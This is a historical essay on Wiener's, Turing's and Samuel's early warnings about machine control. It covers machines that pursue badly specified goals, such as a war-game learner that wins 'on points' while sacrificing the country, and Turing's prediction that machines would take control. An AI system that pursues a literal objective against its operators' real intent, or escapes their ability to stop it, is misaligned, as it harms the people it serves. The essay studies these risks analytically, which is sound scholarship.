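The historian Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, traces their paper to Wiener and Bigelow's wartime work on an anti-aircraft predictor. An aeroplane flew so fast that a gunner had to aim at where it would be when the shell arrived. The simplest method assumed that the plane would keep flying straight, but the pilot would probably start to dodge after the first shell burst, and the predictor had to allow for that.

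Wiener noticed that the pilot could not dodge freely. Too sharp a turn would make him faint and might break up the plane. The controls took time to act, and a frightened man would tend to fall back on his training. The plane's recent path therefore held some information about its next few seconds, which a machine could extract with a mathematical operation. The designer also had to decide what counted as a good prediction. In a 1961 preface, Wiener names the average squared error as the simplest measure and adds that others can be used.

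That choice already allows a gap between the given purpose and the intended one, although Wiener does not say so. Under this measure, a miss of 500 yards counts a hundred times as much as a miss of 50 yards, yet neither brings down the plane. A predictor could improve its score by avoiding wild misses while hitting fewer aircraft.

The definition of purpose does not require the predictor or the torpedo to understand or feel anything. Rosenblueth and colleagues analyse a cat, an amoeba and a machine in the same way, and so far they find no difference in kind between the behaviour of living things and that of machines. Scientists had come to distrust talk of purpose because it seemed to make a future event, the goal, the cause of a present one. The definition avoids this difficulty because the present error steers the machine, which can be fully deterministic. Rosenblueth and colleagues concede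 that their definition is "relatively vague", because so much depends on what an observer may interpret as a goal.

The paper's distinction between a designer's purpose and a machine's is its most useful part for later warnings. If a torpedo homed on the ship that had fired it, its purpose under this definition would be to hit that ship, whatever the crew had wanted. The paper never discusses such a case. The failures it describes, like overshooting a light, are cases of incompetence, in which the machine fails to reach its goal. Nor does anything in the paper suggest that a machine would protect itself. A torpedo corrects the errors its sensors detect, and they don't detect that someone is about to switch it off.

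### *Cybernetics* and the second industrial revolution

By November 1947, when he signed the introduction to *Cybernetics*, Wiener was thinking about automatic factories. A fast computer could serve as a plant's nervous system, with photoelectric cells and thermometers as its senses and motors as its muscles. He thought industry could have factories without workers as soon as it put as much effort into them as had gone into radar during the war. He wrote that this prospect made the dominance of machines, which Butler had imagined as a metaphor, "a most immediate and non-metaphorical problem".

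Wiener goes on to describe mass unemployment. No American labourer with a pick and shovel can live on a wage low enough to compete with a steam shovel. The first industrial revolution had devalued the human arm in this way, and Wiener expected the second to devalue the brain, at least for simple and routine decisions. Skilled scientists and administrators might keep their places, but the average person would eventually have nothing to sell "that it is worth anyone's money to buy".

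In *Cybernetics* (1948), Wiener compared automatic machines to slaves, because anyone who competes with slave labour must accept the conditions of slave labour. He was concerned in this book about the workers who would lose, not about a revolt by the machines. The owners would get exactly what they asked for, but he objected that they judged the machines by the money they saved. He called instead for a society based on "human values other than buying or selling". He took the warning to one or two senior figures in the C.I.O., an American federation of trade unions, who listened sympathetically, but neither they nor he could take the matter further.

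Wiener did not believe that scientists could stop the new technology. He thought that if careful scientists suppressed their work, they would only leave the field to "the most irresponsible and most venal of our engineers". Butler had argued that competition prevents owners from giving up machines, and Wiener applied much the same reasoning to inventors. He advised his colleagues to explain the work to the public and keep to fields far from war and exploitation. Some of them hoped that a better understanding of society would outweigh the power that the new science was giving to the unscrupulous, but Wiener called this "a very slight hope".

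These pages contain little of the modern argument. The machines in them surpass ordinary people only in making routine decisions more cheaply. They do not plan or conceal anything, and people lose control to other people.

### An unpublished essay of 1949

Wiener took up the wording of requests a year later, in his essay "The Machine Age". Lester Markel, the Sunday editor of the *New York Times*, had invited him in 1949 to describe the coming machine age. Markel disliked the first draft, and Wiener wrote a second. The newspaper then asked him to send the first again so that it could combine the two, but he was travelling in Mexico and gave up the project. The essay remained among his papers until Anders Fernstedt, an independent scholar, found it in December 2012. The reporter John Markoff published long excerpts in the *Times* in 2013. The essay could not have influenced readers in the 1950s,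 but it shows how Wiener's thinking had changed.

Most of the excerpts repeat the warning about factories and explain more fully how the machines would work. "Taping", Wiener's term for what is now called programming, fixes the order of the steps. Gauges report both what the machine has done and what it should have done. Builders can let the machine learn by allowing its performance and outside events to change the taping. According to Wiener, such a machine is limited mostly by how well its users understand "the objects to be attained", what they know about each stage of the process, and whether they can combine the stages logically.

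Near the end, Wiener warns that the machines will do "what we ask them to do" rather than "what we ought to ask them to do". He supports this with a modern short story about wishes, W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw". He gave this kind of evidence more weight in 1960. The warning comes close to the distinction between a given purpose and an intended one, but it is ambiguous. People who ask for the wrong thing may have described poorly what they want, or they may have described it perfectly but wanted something foolish, in which case the given and intended purposes are the same. Wiener's next remark, that people with great power are likely to use it stupidly, fits the second reading better.

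Wiener also warns that every bit of independence people give a machine that learns is "a degree of possible defiance of our wishes". If experience changes the machine's program, its later behavior no longer depends only on what its programmers wrote, and it may do something they would have forbidden. A learning machine could defy its owner's wishes in this sense without rebelling, or even having any representation of the owner.

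Wiener claims more than this reason supports. He compares the machines to a genie that will not willingly return to its bottle, and sees no reason to expect them to be "well disposed to us". He doesn't explain why a machine that has learned something unwelcome would also resist correction. He therefore only asserts the fifth element of the modern argument, the loss of the power to stop or correct the machine. He also only asserts the eighth. He writes that we can be humble and live well with machines, "or we can be arrogant and die", but he does not trace the steps from a disobedient machine to the death of humanity.

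### *The Human Use of Human Beings*

Wiener reached a wide public with *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950). Its chapter on the future of communication machines discusses a proposal by the Dominican friar Dominique Dubarle, who had reviewed *Cybernetics* in *Le Monde* at the end of 1948. Dubarle imagined a governing machine, a computer that would gather information about a whole society, treat politics as a game and work out the best moves for the state. Wiener feared that a few people would use such a machine to control everyone else, and that politicians might govern as narrowly and indifferently as a machine even without having one. He thought the machine would be far too crude to seize power on its own.

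Wiener concludes that the danger to society comes from "what man makes of" the machine. He presents this as Butler's warning, since Butler's machines could act only through people. But he also advises readers not to take Butler's foresight too seriously, because nobody in Butler's day understood how automata behave. In 1948 he had used Butler to say that the problem was now literal, but in the later text he treats the prophecies of *Erewhon* more as striking figures of speech than as science.

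Wiener then considers letting machines make decisions for people. A machine that cannot learn will be "completely literal-minded" and apply its rule as written, even in cases that nobody had in mind when writing it. If it can learn, it will "in no way be obliged" to decide as its owners would have, or in a way that they could accept. This is a better argument than the one in the unpublished essay because it shows that people cannot avoid the problem by switching from one kind of machine to the other. Wiener warns that they must keep checking the machine in either case.

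Wiener's remedy is to examine the laws of the machine's action in advance, and to let it decide only if those laws rest on acceptable principles. This is sensible advice for a fixed rule, though a long rule may be hard to follow in practice. The advice is less useful for a machine that learns, because the machine may change its rules after the inspection. Wiener offers no separate remedy for that case, but insists that the owner remains responsible.

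In the same pages, Wiener still mixes two faults that he had not separated in his 1949 essay, people choosing poor purposes and machines taking instructions too literally. He complains that Americans have plenty of "know-how" but little "know-what", the ability to decide what their purposes should be. His example is a prominent engineer who bought an expensive player-piano because the mechanism fascinated him, though he had no particular interest in the music. The engineer got what he intended, and Wiener criticizes him for intending it. A machine that did exactly what its owner intended would make this fault worse, whereas a machine that takes instructions too literally can harm even someone whose aims are good.

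Wiener applies the warning to "machines of flesh and blood", such as government bureaus, armies and corporations, when they use people as cogs. The warning therefore doesn't require a machine cleverer than its owner, or even a machine in the ordinary sense. A clerk who applies a bad rule without thinking does the same damage as a circuit would. The comparison makes the warning easier to believe, because most readers have dealt with such an office. It also shows how much the warning differs from the modern argument, in which people cannot simply overrule the machine because its abilities exceed theirs.

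A machine with modest abilities could still do enormous harm if people connected it to something powerful. Bynum points out in *Norbert Wiener's Vision* that the same chapter warns against letting game-playing computers set military strategy. Because the weapons are so powerful, a single bad choice by such a computer would be enough to cause enormous harm.

The book first appeared in 1950. Bynum describes the 1954 edition as "significantly revised", and the passages on literal-minded and learning machines appear in it. The change Wiener himself reports is in his view of employers. Since the first edition he had attended two large meetings with business managers, many of whom had seen the social dangers and accepted some responsibility for them, so he no longer felt as "thoroughly pessimistic" as he had been. He still predicts unemployment that will make the depression of the 1930s look like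 "a pleasant joke", and still warns that the new industrial revolution may destroy humanity if people use it unintelligently. Well-meaning managers could reduce the harm from unemployment by sharing out the work and the profits, but they would be as exposed as anyone else to a machine that took them literally. Wiener still tells readers that "the hour is very late" at the end of the chapter on decisions.

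### Turing on the radio, 1951

Turing had by then moved to Manchester, where the university had one of the first working computers. In or around 1951 he gave two radio talks on thinking machines. One of them, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (Turing, 1951), was for *The '51 Society*, a BBC discussion programme made in Manchester in which a panel debated each week's guest. In it he attacked the claim that "You cannot make a machine to think for you".

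Turing proposed to start with a fairly simple machine and educate it. The machine would keep "indexes of experiences", ordered lists recording the situations it had met, what it had done in each, and whether the outcome was good or bad. With a suitable range of experience, it could grow into a more elaborate machine that coped with far more situations. Turing does not raise the problem that someone has to decide which outcomes count as good, and that a teacher's marks may not match what the teacher wants.

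At the end of the talk, Turing supposes that such machines are possible and asks what would follow. He expects them to surpass human powers before long, since they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. He concludes that people should expect the machines to take control at some stage, as Butler's *Erewhon* describes.

Turing's reference to Butler is odd, because the machines in Butler's treatise need no intelligence and gain power through their owners' dependence and rivalry, whereas Turing expects machines to take control because they think better than people. He gives a reason to expect machines to become more able, but he does not explain why such machines would want to rule or how they would overcome people who objected. The rapid improvement he predicts also differs from the kind in the sixth element of the modern argument, because his machines improve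 by learning and talking, and he does not suggest that they would design their successors.

The other talk, *Can Digital Computers Think?*, was broadcast on 15 May 1951. It was the third of five talks by British computer pioneers on the BBC's Third Programme, a service for serious music and ideas. Jones (2004), in *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines*, reports that a typical broadcast on the service had drawn about 90,000 listeners two years earlier.

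Turing spends most of this talk on whether machines could think. He argues that a digital computer, with the right program, can give the same answers as any other machine that takes in data and prints results, so if a brain is a machine of that sort, a computer can behave like a brain. He acknowledges that this assumes the brain's behaviour can be calculated, at least in principle, and that the physicist Arthur Eddington had denied this because of quantum mechanics. The computer would also need enough speed and enough storage, probably at least a hundred times that of the Manchester machine. Above all, nobody yet knew what program to write. Turing still thought it probable that by the end of the century a machine could answer typed questions so well that people would find it extremely difficult to tell its answers from a man's.

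Turing raises the danger only when explaining why people dislike the idea of thinking machines. If a machine can think, he says, it might think more intelligently than people do, "and then where should we be?" Even if people kept the machines subservient, "for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments", they would feel greatly humbled as a species. He compares this with the possibility of pigs or rats overtaking humanity, which worries nobody because it would take millions of years. The danger from machines, he says, is much closer and "can give us anxiety", because if it comes at all, it will almost certainly come within a thousand years.

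In his remark about the power supply, Turing grants for the sake of argument that the switch would work, and says that people would be humiliated anyway. He does not say that the switch would fail or that a machine would try to protect it. The harm he describes is a loss of standing, well short of a catastrophe in Bostrom's sense. His prediction in the other talk that machines will take control is more alarming. He may have been more cautious before a national audience, or he may not have settled the question. But he refused to comfort his listeners with the promise that some human quality would always be beyond machines, because he did not believe it.

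Jones could find only one review of any of the five broadcasts. Martin Armstrong, writing in the BBC's weekly *The Listener*, admitted that he disliked the idea of a thinking machine, "not, however, because it frightens me". He thought it was a misuse of the word "think".

### Ability and delegation

Both men saw that a machine may do things its programmer did not expect, but they reacted in nearly opposite ways. Turing answered the old objection that computers only follow orders by saying that people can give a machine orders without knowing what will come of them. He thought people should be pleased when a machine surprises them, as a teacher is when a pupil does something nobody taught him. Wiener considered the same fact from the position of someone who has to live with the machine's decision. A surprising proof is welcome because a mathematician can check it before using it, but a surprising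 decision about a factory or a war may take effect before anyone has looked at it.

They also imagined different people in control of the switch. In Turing's talk, the operators know that the machine is a rival and turn off the power when it suits them. Wiener criticises decision-makers who hand a problem to a machine because they want to stop thinking about it. A working switch does not protect them, because they may see nothing wrong until the harm is done.

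The danger Turing described could arise only after someone found a program that he admitted nobody knew how to write. Wiener wrote in 1949 that the control machines he feared were "now on the verge of being built", and those that followed instructions literally needed no scientific breakthrough. But his worry gives less reason to expect a permanent loss of control, since people who notice a bad result from a simple machine can usually take the decision back. Turing's machines might be too clever for people to do this, although he never says what the machines would be trying to achieve.

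## Wiener's 1960 Argument About the Purpose Put into the Machine

On 27 December 1959, Wiener gave a lecture in Chicago to a committee on science and human welfare of the American Association for the Advancement of Science. The association's journal, *Science*, printed a four-page adaptation the following May. In this paper, *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) joins two worries, that people describe their purposes badly and that machines act too quickly for anyone to step in. Writers on AI still quote the sentence in which he connects them.

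### Originality and control

Wiener begins with the popular belief that nothing can come out of a machine unless someone has put it in. People often took this to mean that a machine must remain subject to its makers, who could interrupt it or change its policy whenever they liked. Many of them had dismissed Butler's prediction on these grounds. Wiener wants to reject the belief "in its entirety". Later that year, Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer behind a famous checkers program, restated the belief to argue against Wiener. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist* quotes his restatement.

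The belief conflates where a machine's behaviour comes from with whether people can interrupt it. Something can lack originality and still be impossible to stop, like a boulder rolling downhill. Even if a programmer had foreseen the form of every step a machine could take, he might still be too slow to stop it.

Wiener's argument about control therefore depends on how quickly people can understand and respond to machines. He allows that people may eventually be able to understand any machine, but perhaps only years after it has finished its task. Over a limited range, machines already act faster and more precisely than people, so they can outdo people at a task without being more intelligent. By the time people can effectively criticize what a machine does, their criticism may no longer matter. His example is a driver whose perfectly obedient car, with working brakes, hits a wall before he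 can react to what he sees.

### Machines that outplay their programmers

Originality still matters, because it makes a machine's behaviour harder to foresee. Wiener takes his evidence from games. The game theory of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern assumes that each player finds the best reply to the other's best play. This works for noughts and crosses, where a player can check every possibility, but nobody can do that in chess or checkers. Good players rely on incomplete judgements and on what they know of their opponents. Admiral Nelson did too, and he could attack boldly because he knew from the record that the continental navies lacked experience. Wiener argues that if Nelson had assumed a perfect enemy, he would have faced a long, indecisive and possibly losing war.

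Wiener sorts policies into levels. A game-playing machine of the lowest type gives fixed numerical weights to features such as captured pieces and mobility, and makes whichever move scores highest. A learning machine also reviews the record between games, works out which weights would have corresponded best to winning, and uses them in later play. A further level of policy determines how much of the record still counts, since old games become less relevant as the theory of the game develops.

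Suppose a program gives three points for capturing a piece and one point for each extra square its pieces can reach. It will prefer a capture to a move that opens up two squares. If the program then moves up a level, reviews past games and raises the weight for mobility from one to two, the move that opens up two squares scores four points and the program plays it instead. This may surprise the programmer, because nobody has edited the program.

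According to Wiener, checkers machines of this kind could clearly beat their programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play and training. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, Samuel (1959) wrote that a program could become a better player than its author in less time, after 8 or 10 hours of machine play.

Wiener concludes that such machines "most definitely escape from the completely effective control" of their makers. The word "completely" matters because the checkers programmer could no longer dictate or predict the moves, but he could still stop the machine whenever he liked. A lost game of checkers also does no harm. The program is good evidence that a person can lose the ability to foresee what a machine will do, but not that he loses the ability to stop it.

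Wiener acknowledged that the checkers programs finished games clumsily and that the chess programs played only at a fair amateur level. Friends of his who worked on the problem expected a machine to play master-level chess within 10 to 25 years, but he declined to make that forecast himself. According to a reader's note on an online copy of his article, it took about 23 years.

### A war won on points

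Wiener thought it quite likely that people would use learning machines to decide when to press the button in a nuclear war. Real wars could not supply the experience these machines would need, because fighting enough wars to train a machine properly would probably leave humanity "already wiped out", and the weapons would have changed in the meantime. Programmers would have to train the machine on war games, as staff colleges train officers.

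Wiener writes that if a war game's rules for victory do not match "what we actually wish for our country", the machine may well find a policy that wins "a nominal victory on points" but sacrifices everything the country cares about, including its survival.

Wiener doesn't spell out the scoring, but suppose the game awards 10 points for each enemy missile base destroyed and deducts nothing for the country's own losses. One plan destroys eight of the ten bases and keeps all 20 of the country's cities safe, which earns 80 points. Another destroys all ten bases but provokes a counterattack that levels every city, which earns 100. The machine will choose the second plan. Further practice will not help, because it makes the machine better at scoring points under the same flawed rules. Subtracting five points for each lost city would reduce the second plan's score to zero, but the scoring would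 still omit anything else its designers forgot, such as poisoned farmland.

The war game is Wiener's best argument so far for the second element of the modern case, the gap between the given purpose and the intended one. His unpublished 1949 essay left it unclear whether people would want foolish things or would ask badly for sensible ones. In the war game they ask badly for a sensible thing, since the country wants to survive and the rules leave that out. Wiener also gives a reason to expect such a gap. People have to train the machine on a substitute for war, using a score that somebody made up.

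Officers watching the games would catch crude mistakes. If the simulation included cities, they would see the cities burn and correct the rules before connecting the machine to any weapons. But they would not see harm that the simulation leaves out, and a real war, which would reveal that harm, is too destructive to use as a test.

### The clever slave

Wiener next compares intelligent machines with slaves. A slaveholder wants his slave to be both intelligent enough to help him and obedient, but "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". Wiener imagines a clever Greek philosopher, enslaved by a less intelligent Roman, who ends up directing his master's actions. He says that as machines work at a higher level, the machine dominance that Butler foresaw comes nearer.

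Wiener's comparison of a machine to an enslaved philosopher works better as a point about delegation than as a warning about rebellion. The philosopher has wishes that his master frustrates, but Wiener gives no reason to think a machine would have any. A master who insists on approving every step gains little from his slave's better judgement. If he defers to that judgement, he gains more, but the slave is then making the decisions. This would happen even with an assistant that had no wishes, and it is close to what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls passive loss of control.

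Wiener argued that machines were superior to people at particular tasks, but he left open whether they would become superior in general. He considered the brain much better at the higher areas of logic because it can change itself into what amounts to a new machine, while the machines of his day relied on speed and accuracy. He expected the brain to stay ahead at some level for a long time, although that level might "shift upwards and upwards", and he saw no definite limit to how far machines could go.

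### A working switch and no information

Wiener says that with programming of this kind, designers and operators do not really understand many of the steps a machine takes to reach its conclusions. They may then fail to foresee consequences outside the game in time to stop the machine.

Wiener returns to feedback to explain why an off switch is not enough. People also rely on feedback to control their actions, so an operator needs information as much as he needs controls. Wiener compares the operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles and motor nerves may be sound. The patient can't stand up because he receives no signals from his muscles and tendons about his position or whether he is about to fall. Similarly, when a machine handles incoming data faster than people can, "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off".

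Turing's remark about turning off the power at strategic moments assumes that the operators know which moments are strategic.

Wiener's argument involves two feedback loops, which he does not explicitly separate. The inner loop keeps the machine on course for its given purpose, as in a homing torpedo. In the outer loop, a person compares the results with what he wanted and corrects the machine. The inner loop can work perfectly while the outer one fails, and the better the inner loop works, the more reliably the machine will reach a badly chosen goal despite obstacles.

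When the outer loop is too slow, the owner's instruction becomes what engineers call open-loop control, an action that nobody adjusts once it has begun, like throwing a dart. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robotics, recommends this method for repeatable surroundings and for movements too fast for sensor feedback to guide, but warns that it cannot correct errors that appear only after the movement begins. Because of this limitation, Wiener thinks people must settle the purpose in advance.

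### Wishes, genies and bottles

Wiener illustrates the danger with three tales and the example of a factory. In the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, a boy enchants a broom to carry water while his master is out, and the broom nearly drowns him before the sorcerer returns. Wiener adds that the boy might have drowned even if he had a library of spells, because he would have had to look up the right one. The boy's wish was reasonable and the broom fulfilled it, but he had no quick way to stop the broom.

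In W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", which Wiener had already used in 1949, a man wishes on a talisman for £200. Soon afterwards an official from the factory where his son works comes to tell the family that the machinery has killed him and that the company is offering them £200. The father gets the sum he wished for, but he had not thought to add that his son should live.

The third tale, the *Arabian Nights* story of the fisherman and the genie, is a poor fit for Wiener's claim that all these stories assume magic to be literal-minded. The genie is hostile from the start and has sworn to kill the fisherman who frees him, so no wording of a request would have helped.

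Stories are also poor evidence about machines. An author chose the most painful way for the father to get his £200, whereas an ordinary machine with the same task would take the easiest way, which might be harmless. "The Monkey's Paw" shows that a request can leave out something that matters, but not how often the omission will lead to disaster.

Wiener makes the same point without magic, using the example of a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. Its owner may be bankrupted by a huge stock of unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

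Wiener gives no figures, but suppose the factory makes 10,000 bottles a day and sells 6,000. Its stock of unsold bottles grows by 4,000 a day and reaches 720,000 after 180 days. By the measure in the program, the factory has still done as well as possible, because it has made 1.8 million bottles, the most it could.

### The sentence and its premises

Wiener then generalises that people should expect trouble whenever they work towards a common purpose with an agency "essentially foreign" to them and communicate that purpose incompletely. His central sentence follows immediately. The passage contains two premises and a piece of advice.

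- People have given a machine an incomplete account of what they want from it.
- Once the machine has started, its action is "so fast and irrevocable" that they lack the information to intervene before it is complete.
- They had therefore better make sure beforehand that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire", and no mere "colorful imitation".

Neither premise would justify the advice alone. An owner who can watch and correct the machine can fix an incomplete instruction later, and if the instruction is complete, it does not matter that nobody can interrupt the machine. The argument also assumes that a wrong result would do considerable harm, which is obvious in war but less obvious in checkers.

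Wiener wrote "fast *and* irrevocable", and the danger is greatest when an action is both. If a program misfiles a thousand letters in a second, a clerk can sort them again. Felling a forest is irrevocable, but if a machine takes a year to do it, the owner can stop it after the first trees. "Fast" must also be relative to how quickly the person in charge notices. The bottle factory takes six months to ruin its owner, which is slow by ordinary standards, but it counts as fast because the owner takes even longer to find out.

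Wiener's conclusion is advice about what to do before starting a machine, but it is hard to act on. If communication between people and machines is normally incomplete, nobody can easily be "quite sure" of having put in the right purpose, and Wiener offers no method for becoming sure. The sensible inference, which Wiener doesn't state explicitly, is that an owner who is not sure should either keep the power to intervene or leave the machine off.

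Philosophers have since tried to say what complete communication would require. LaCroix (2022), in *The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial*, starts from the principal-agent problem in economics, which can arise whenever one party acts on behalf of another. He argues that this is mainly a problem of unequal information, that aligning a machine's objectives with human values has the same structure, and that solving it therefore requires a way to pass information between the parties. He concludes that communicating complicated values requires something as rich as human language.

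That fits Wiener's talk of incomplete communication. But LaCroix's examples include a car mechanic who recommends needless repairs, and who has both private knowledge and an interest in misusing it, while the bottle factory has neither. The factory's owner knew that a bottle nobody buys is worth nothing to him, and he failed to pass this on. Language alone would not have been enough, since the father in "The Monkey's Paw" made his wish in ordinary English. This does not refute LaCroix, who claims only that language is necessary.

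Later writers do not always keep both premises. Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021), in *The Challenge of Value Alignment*, quote Wiener's central sentence but replace its mention of speed and missing data with an ellipsis. The shortened version omits the reason people cannot interfere with the machine, so a reader might well suppose that the machine is resisting them. A piece in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2015) keeps the timing argument, explaining that control means little if people can't impose it until too late. *Governing AI Agents* (2025), a legal study that also quotes Wiener, reports a similar view among computer scientists, that incomplete goals will cause more trouble as people use AI agents in more important settings with limited human oversight.

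### How much time people have

The premise about speed can be made exact. Let *n* be the time people need to notice that something is wrong, *u* the time to understand it, *a* the time for their action to take effect, and *h* the time until the harm is irreversible, all counted from the moment the fault begins. People can prevent the harm only if

*n* + *u* + *a* < *h*.

Wiener never writes this down, but his examples of the driver, the ataxia patient and the apprentice all share it. A faster machine usually makes *h* smaller. A machine that is hard to understand makes *u* larger, so people can lose control of it even when it isn't especially fast.

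Safety engineers use almost the same condition. *Centralization potential of automotive E/E architectures* (2024) gives the ISO 26262 rule for cars, under which the time to detect a fault plus the time to reach a safe state must be less than the time between the fault and the hazardous event. In chemical plants, the available period is called the "process safety time", which EEMUA's *Process Safety Time* defines as the time from the failure to the hazardous event if no safety function acts.

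In *Determination of Alarm Safety Response Time*, Akintoye and Harrow (2016) estimated how long an operator has to respond after an alarm. They divided the difference between the alarm level and the dangerous level by how fast the reading changes. One of their alarms sounds when the gas leaving a compressor reaches 80°C, and the compressor's limit is 120°C. If the temperature rose by 8 degrees a minute (an invented rate), the operator would have five minutes to detect the problem, understand it, decide and act. The industry guideline they cited recommends at least 20 to 30 minutes. In all three faults they simulated in a xylene plant, involving temperature, pressure and liquid level, the available time fell well below that minimum. They concluded that an alarm for a human operator would not be effective protection.

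Engineers usually answer with an automatic shutdown, which Wiener does not consider. This only partly answers him, because although an automatic device can act within seconds, someone must still choose the right purpose for it beforehand. That is much easier for "Stop the compressor before it reaches 120°C" than for "win the war". The method works only as well as people can identify the dangerous condition in advance and measure it.

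On 1 August 2012 the stockbroking firm Knight Capital failed all three parts of the condition. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes what happened. Knight had installed new trading software on eight servers, but a technician missed one, which still held a routine that the firm had stopped using years before. The routine filled a customer's order by sending many smaller orders to the market. It had once stopped when a counter showed that the customer's order was complete, but Knight had since moved the counter to another part of the program. While trying to fill 212 customer orders, the server traded more than 397 million shares in 45 minutes, and Knight lost over $460 million.

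Staff took too long to notice the fault because they did not normally read the kind of automated message that mentioned it, 97 of which had arrived before the market opened. At the opening, senior staff saw a large position building up, but they could not quickly work out where it came from because the account mixed trades from several sources. They then tried to fix the problem by removing the new software from the seven servers that were working properly, which caused those servers to run the old routine as well. Another part of Knight's system had registered all along that the customers' orders were complete, but the router sending out the trades did not receive this information, so it closely resembled Wiener's patient with sound muscles and no sense of position.

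The Knight case supports Wiener's premise about time but is weak evidence for his premise about purpose, because the trouble began with a botched installation, not a poor description of what the firm wanted. The SEC also found that Knight had no automatic control to halt trading when its total position passed a set limit, a condition people could easily have specified in advance.

### Two ways to save the bottle factory

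Changing either premise would save the invented bottle factory. Suppose its owner goes bankrupt once he holds 200,000 unsold bottles. At 4,000 a day he reaches that point after 50 days, so *h* is 50. If he checks his stock only twice a year, he goes bankrupt long before he notices. If he gets a stock report every 30 days and needs another 10 days to understand it and stop the line, he acts on day 40, with 160,000 bottles in the warehouse. He loses a lot of money but avoids bankruptcy without improving the machine's instructions.

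He could instead give the factory a better objective, but each new version fixes only the fault that someone has noticed. "Sell as many bottles as possible" removes the reason to pile up stock, although it might lead the factory to sell bottles below cost. "Make as much profit as possible" fixes that but leaves out other things he may care about, such as his workers' safety.

A third arrangement puts the feedback inside the factory. Suppose the owner wants a reserve of 30,000 bottles, and the factory's daily output is 6,000 plus one-tenth of the shortfall from that reserve. When the stock is above 30,000, the shortfall is negative and the factory makes fewer than 6,000. If sales stay at 6,000 a day, the stock settles at 30,000. If the owner has misjudged the market and sells only 5,000 a day, the stock rises to 40,000 and stays there, because at that level the correction cuts output by 1,000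 a day, to match sales. The rule prevents disaster despite its false estimate of sales because it responds to the actual stock.

Engineers could already do all of this in 1960. Simon (1952), in *On the Application of Servomechanism Theory in the Study of Production Control*, had applied the theory of self-correcting machines to factory output, and Simon and Holt (1954) listed feedback theory among several methods that researchers had tried on production rates. Wiener's factory fails because its owner uses none of these methods. It is a fair illustration of what a bad objective does if nobody checks it, but a poor prediction about factories, because their owners can generally see unsold stock building up.

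Built-in feedback responds only to what it was set up to measure. The owner set the factory's rule to measure stock, so it would keep running as usual even if the bottles began to crack in customers' hands. A person who saw the complaints could object, if there was still time, even though nobody had thought of the problem when writing the rule.

### When the process is slower than the person

In the last part of the article, Wiener calls the difference in time scales "one of the chief causes" of danger from learning machines. He adds that control can also fail when the process is much slower than the person. His example is the development of science, for which fifty years are like a day in one person's life. A scientist who helps to create a new technology may not live to learn from its results and correct his course. He has to imagine those results instead, and Wiener warns him against assuming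 that the faster people rush to use their new powers, the better.

This extends the argument well beyond machines. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) traces the idea of control as communication and feedback to Wiener, but finds concepts from that tradition too technical and rigid to capture how AI affects politics and the economy. That criticism is reasonable about the tradition as a whole, but not about Wiener's closing pages, where he treats all of science as something that people steer by feedback, and steer badly. This makes his argument broader but less precise, since nobody can put a number on *h* for the development of science.

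### What the article lacks

Wiener's argument lacks the sixth element of the modern one, fast improvement once machines design better machines. His machines adjust their own weights within a program that people wrote, and people build each more advanced type. He credits the brain with the power to turn itself into a new machine.

No machine in the article has a motive for resisting its owner. The bottle factory would stop at once if someone turned it off. The apprentice's broom and the war machine ignore everything outside their task, but they do not defend the task against interference. Wiener argues well for the fifth element, the loss of the power to stop or correct a machine, but his argument rests entirely on human slowness and ignorance. His warning is easier to accept because it needs no theory of machine motives. The problem he describes is also easier to solve, since better instruments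 and slower procedures would restore control over a machine that does not resist.

Wiener says a wrong purpose could threaten the survival of a nation, which is a smaller harm than a modern reader may remember. He mentions human extinction only when he remarks that it would result from fighting enough real wars to give the machine the experience it needs. A nuclear war that destroyed one country might well destroy others, and a reader could extend the example to an existential catastrophe, but Wiener does not. He also mentions the "catastrophe" of machine dominance that Butler foresaw and offers the slave comparison in support, but he never connects that catastrophe with a badly stated purpose.

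The third element, that intelligence does not correct a bad goal, is harder to grade. Wiener's war machine example depends on this idea, since the machine becomes more skilful while its rules remain wrong. But he never states the idea in general terms, and by the strict reading used for Bostrom's paragraph on the calculating device, he illustrates the claim without making it.

Wiener's learning machines may also seem to contain the seventh element, goals that arise in training and that nobody specified. By his account, they show originality even in how they weight their strategy, and their designers lose sight of what their "real tactical intentions" may be. The abstract of Samuel's paper supports this. Samuel gave his program the rules, "a sense of direction" and a list of features that might matter, but he did not specify their relative importance or whether each should count for or against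 a move. If the program comes to value mobility more than Samuel did, he did not choose that value.

But mobility is a means to an end. The machine gives it weight because it went with winning in past games, and people chose winning as the goal. If mobility stopped helping, the next review of the record should lower its weight. This falls short of the seventh element, which requires a machine that keeps competently pursuing something other than the goal its trainers rewarded.

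The article's closest example of a learned goal replacing the intended one is the checkers programs' weakness in the endgame. The programs used one strategy throughout, and weights that suited a crowded board worked less well on a nearly empty one. A program would have learned a different goal if it had skilfully protected its lead forever without trying to finish the game. Wiener reports only a lack of skill at finishing, and he suggests working out a separate policy for the stage when few pieces remain.

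## Arthur Samuel's Reply and Wiener's Later Answers

On 16 September 1960, four months after Wiener's article appeared, *Science* published a refutation by Arthur Samuel. Samuel was well placed to object, because Wiener's main evidence that machines could escape their makers' control had come from checkers programs like his. "A machine is not a genie", Samuel wrote. It does not work by magic or possess a will, he argued, and apart from the occasional malfunction, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* gives an abridged version of this passage, and the version Freethink quotes includes the words "Wiener, to the contrary".

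Samuel also explained why machines sometimes seem to want things. Their apparent intentions are either those the programmer "specified in advance" or "subsidiary intentions", which follow from these by rules the programmer also specified. For example, a checkers program that gives up a piece to gain room to move does so because its programmer gave it the goal of winning and rules for working out what helps.

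Samuel's reply is a good answer to the fear that a computer will turn on its owner out of spite, like the genie who had sworn to kill the fisherman. But it doesn't address the bottle factory in Wiener's article, which has no will and never malfunctions. The factory causes trouble because its owner specified something other than what he wanted.

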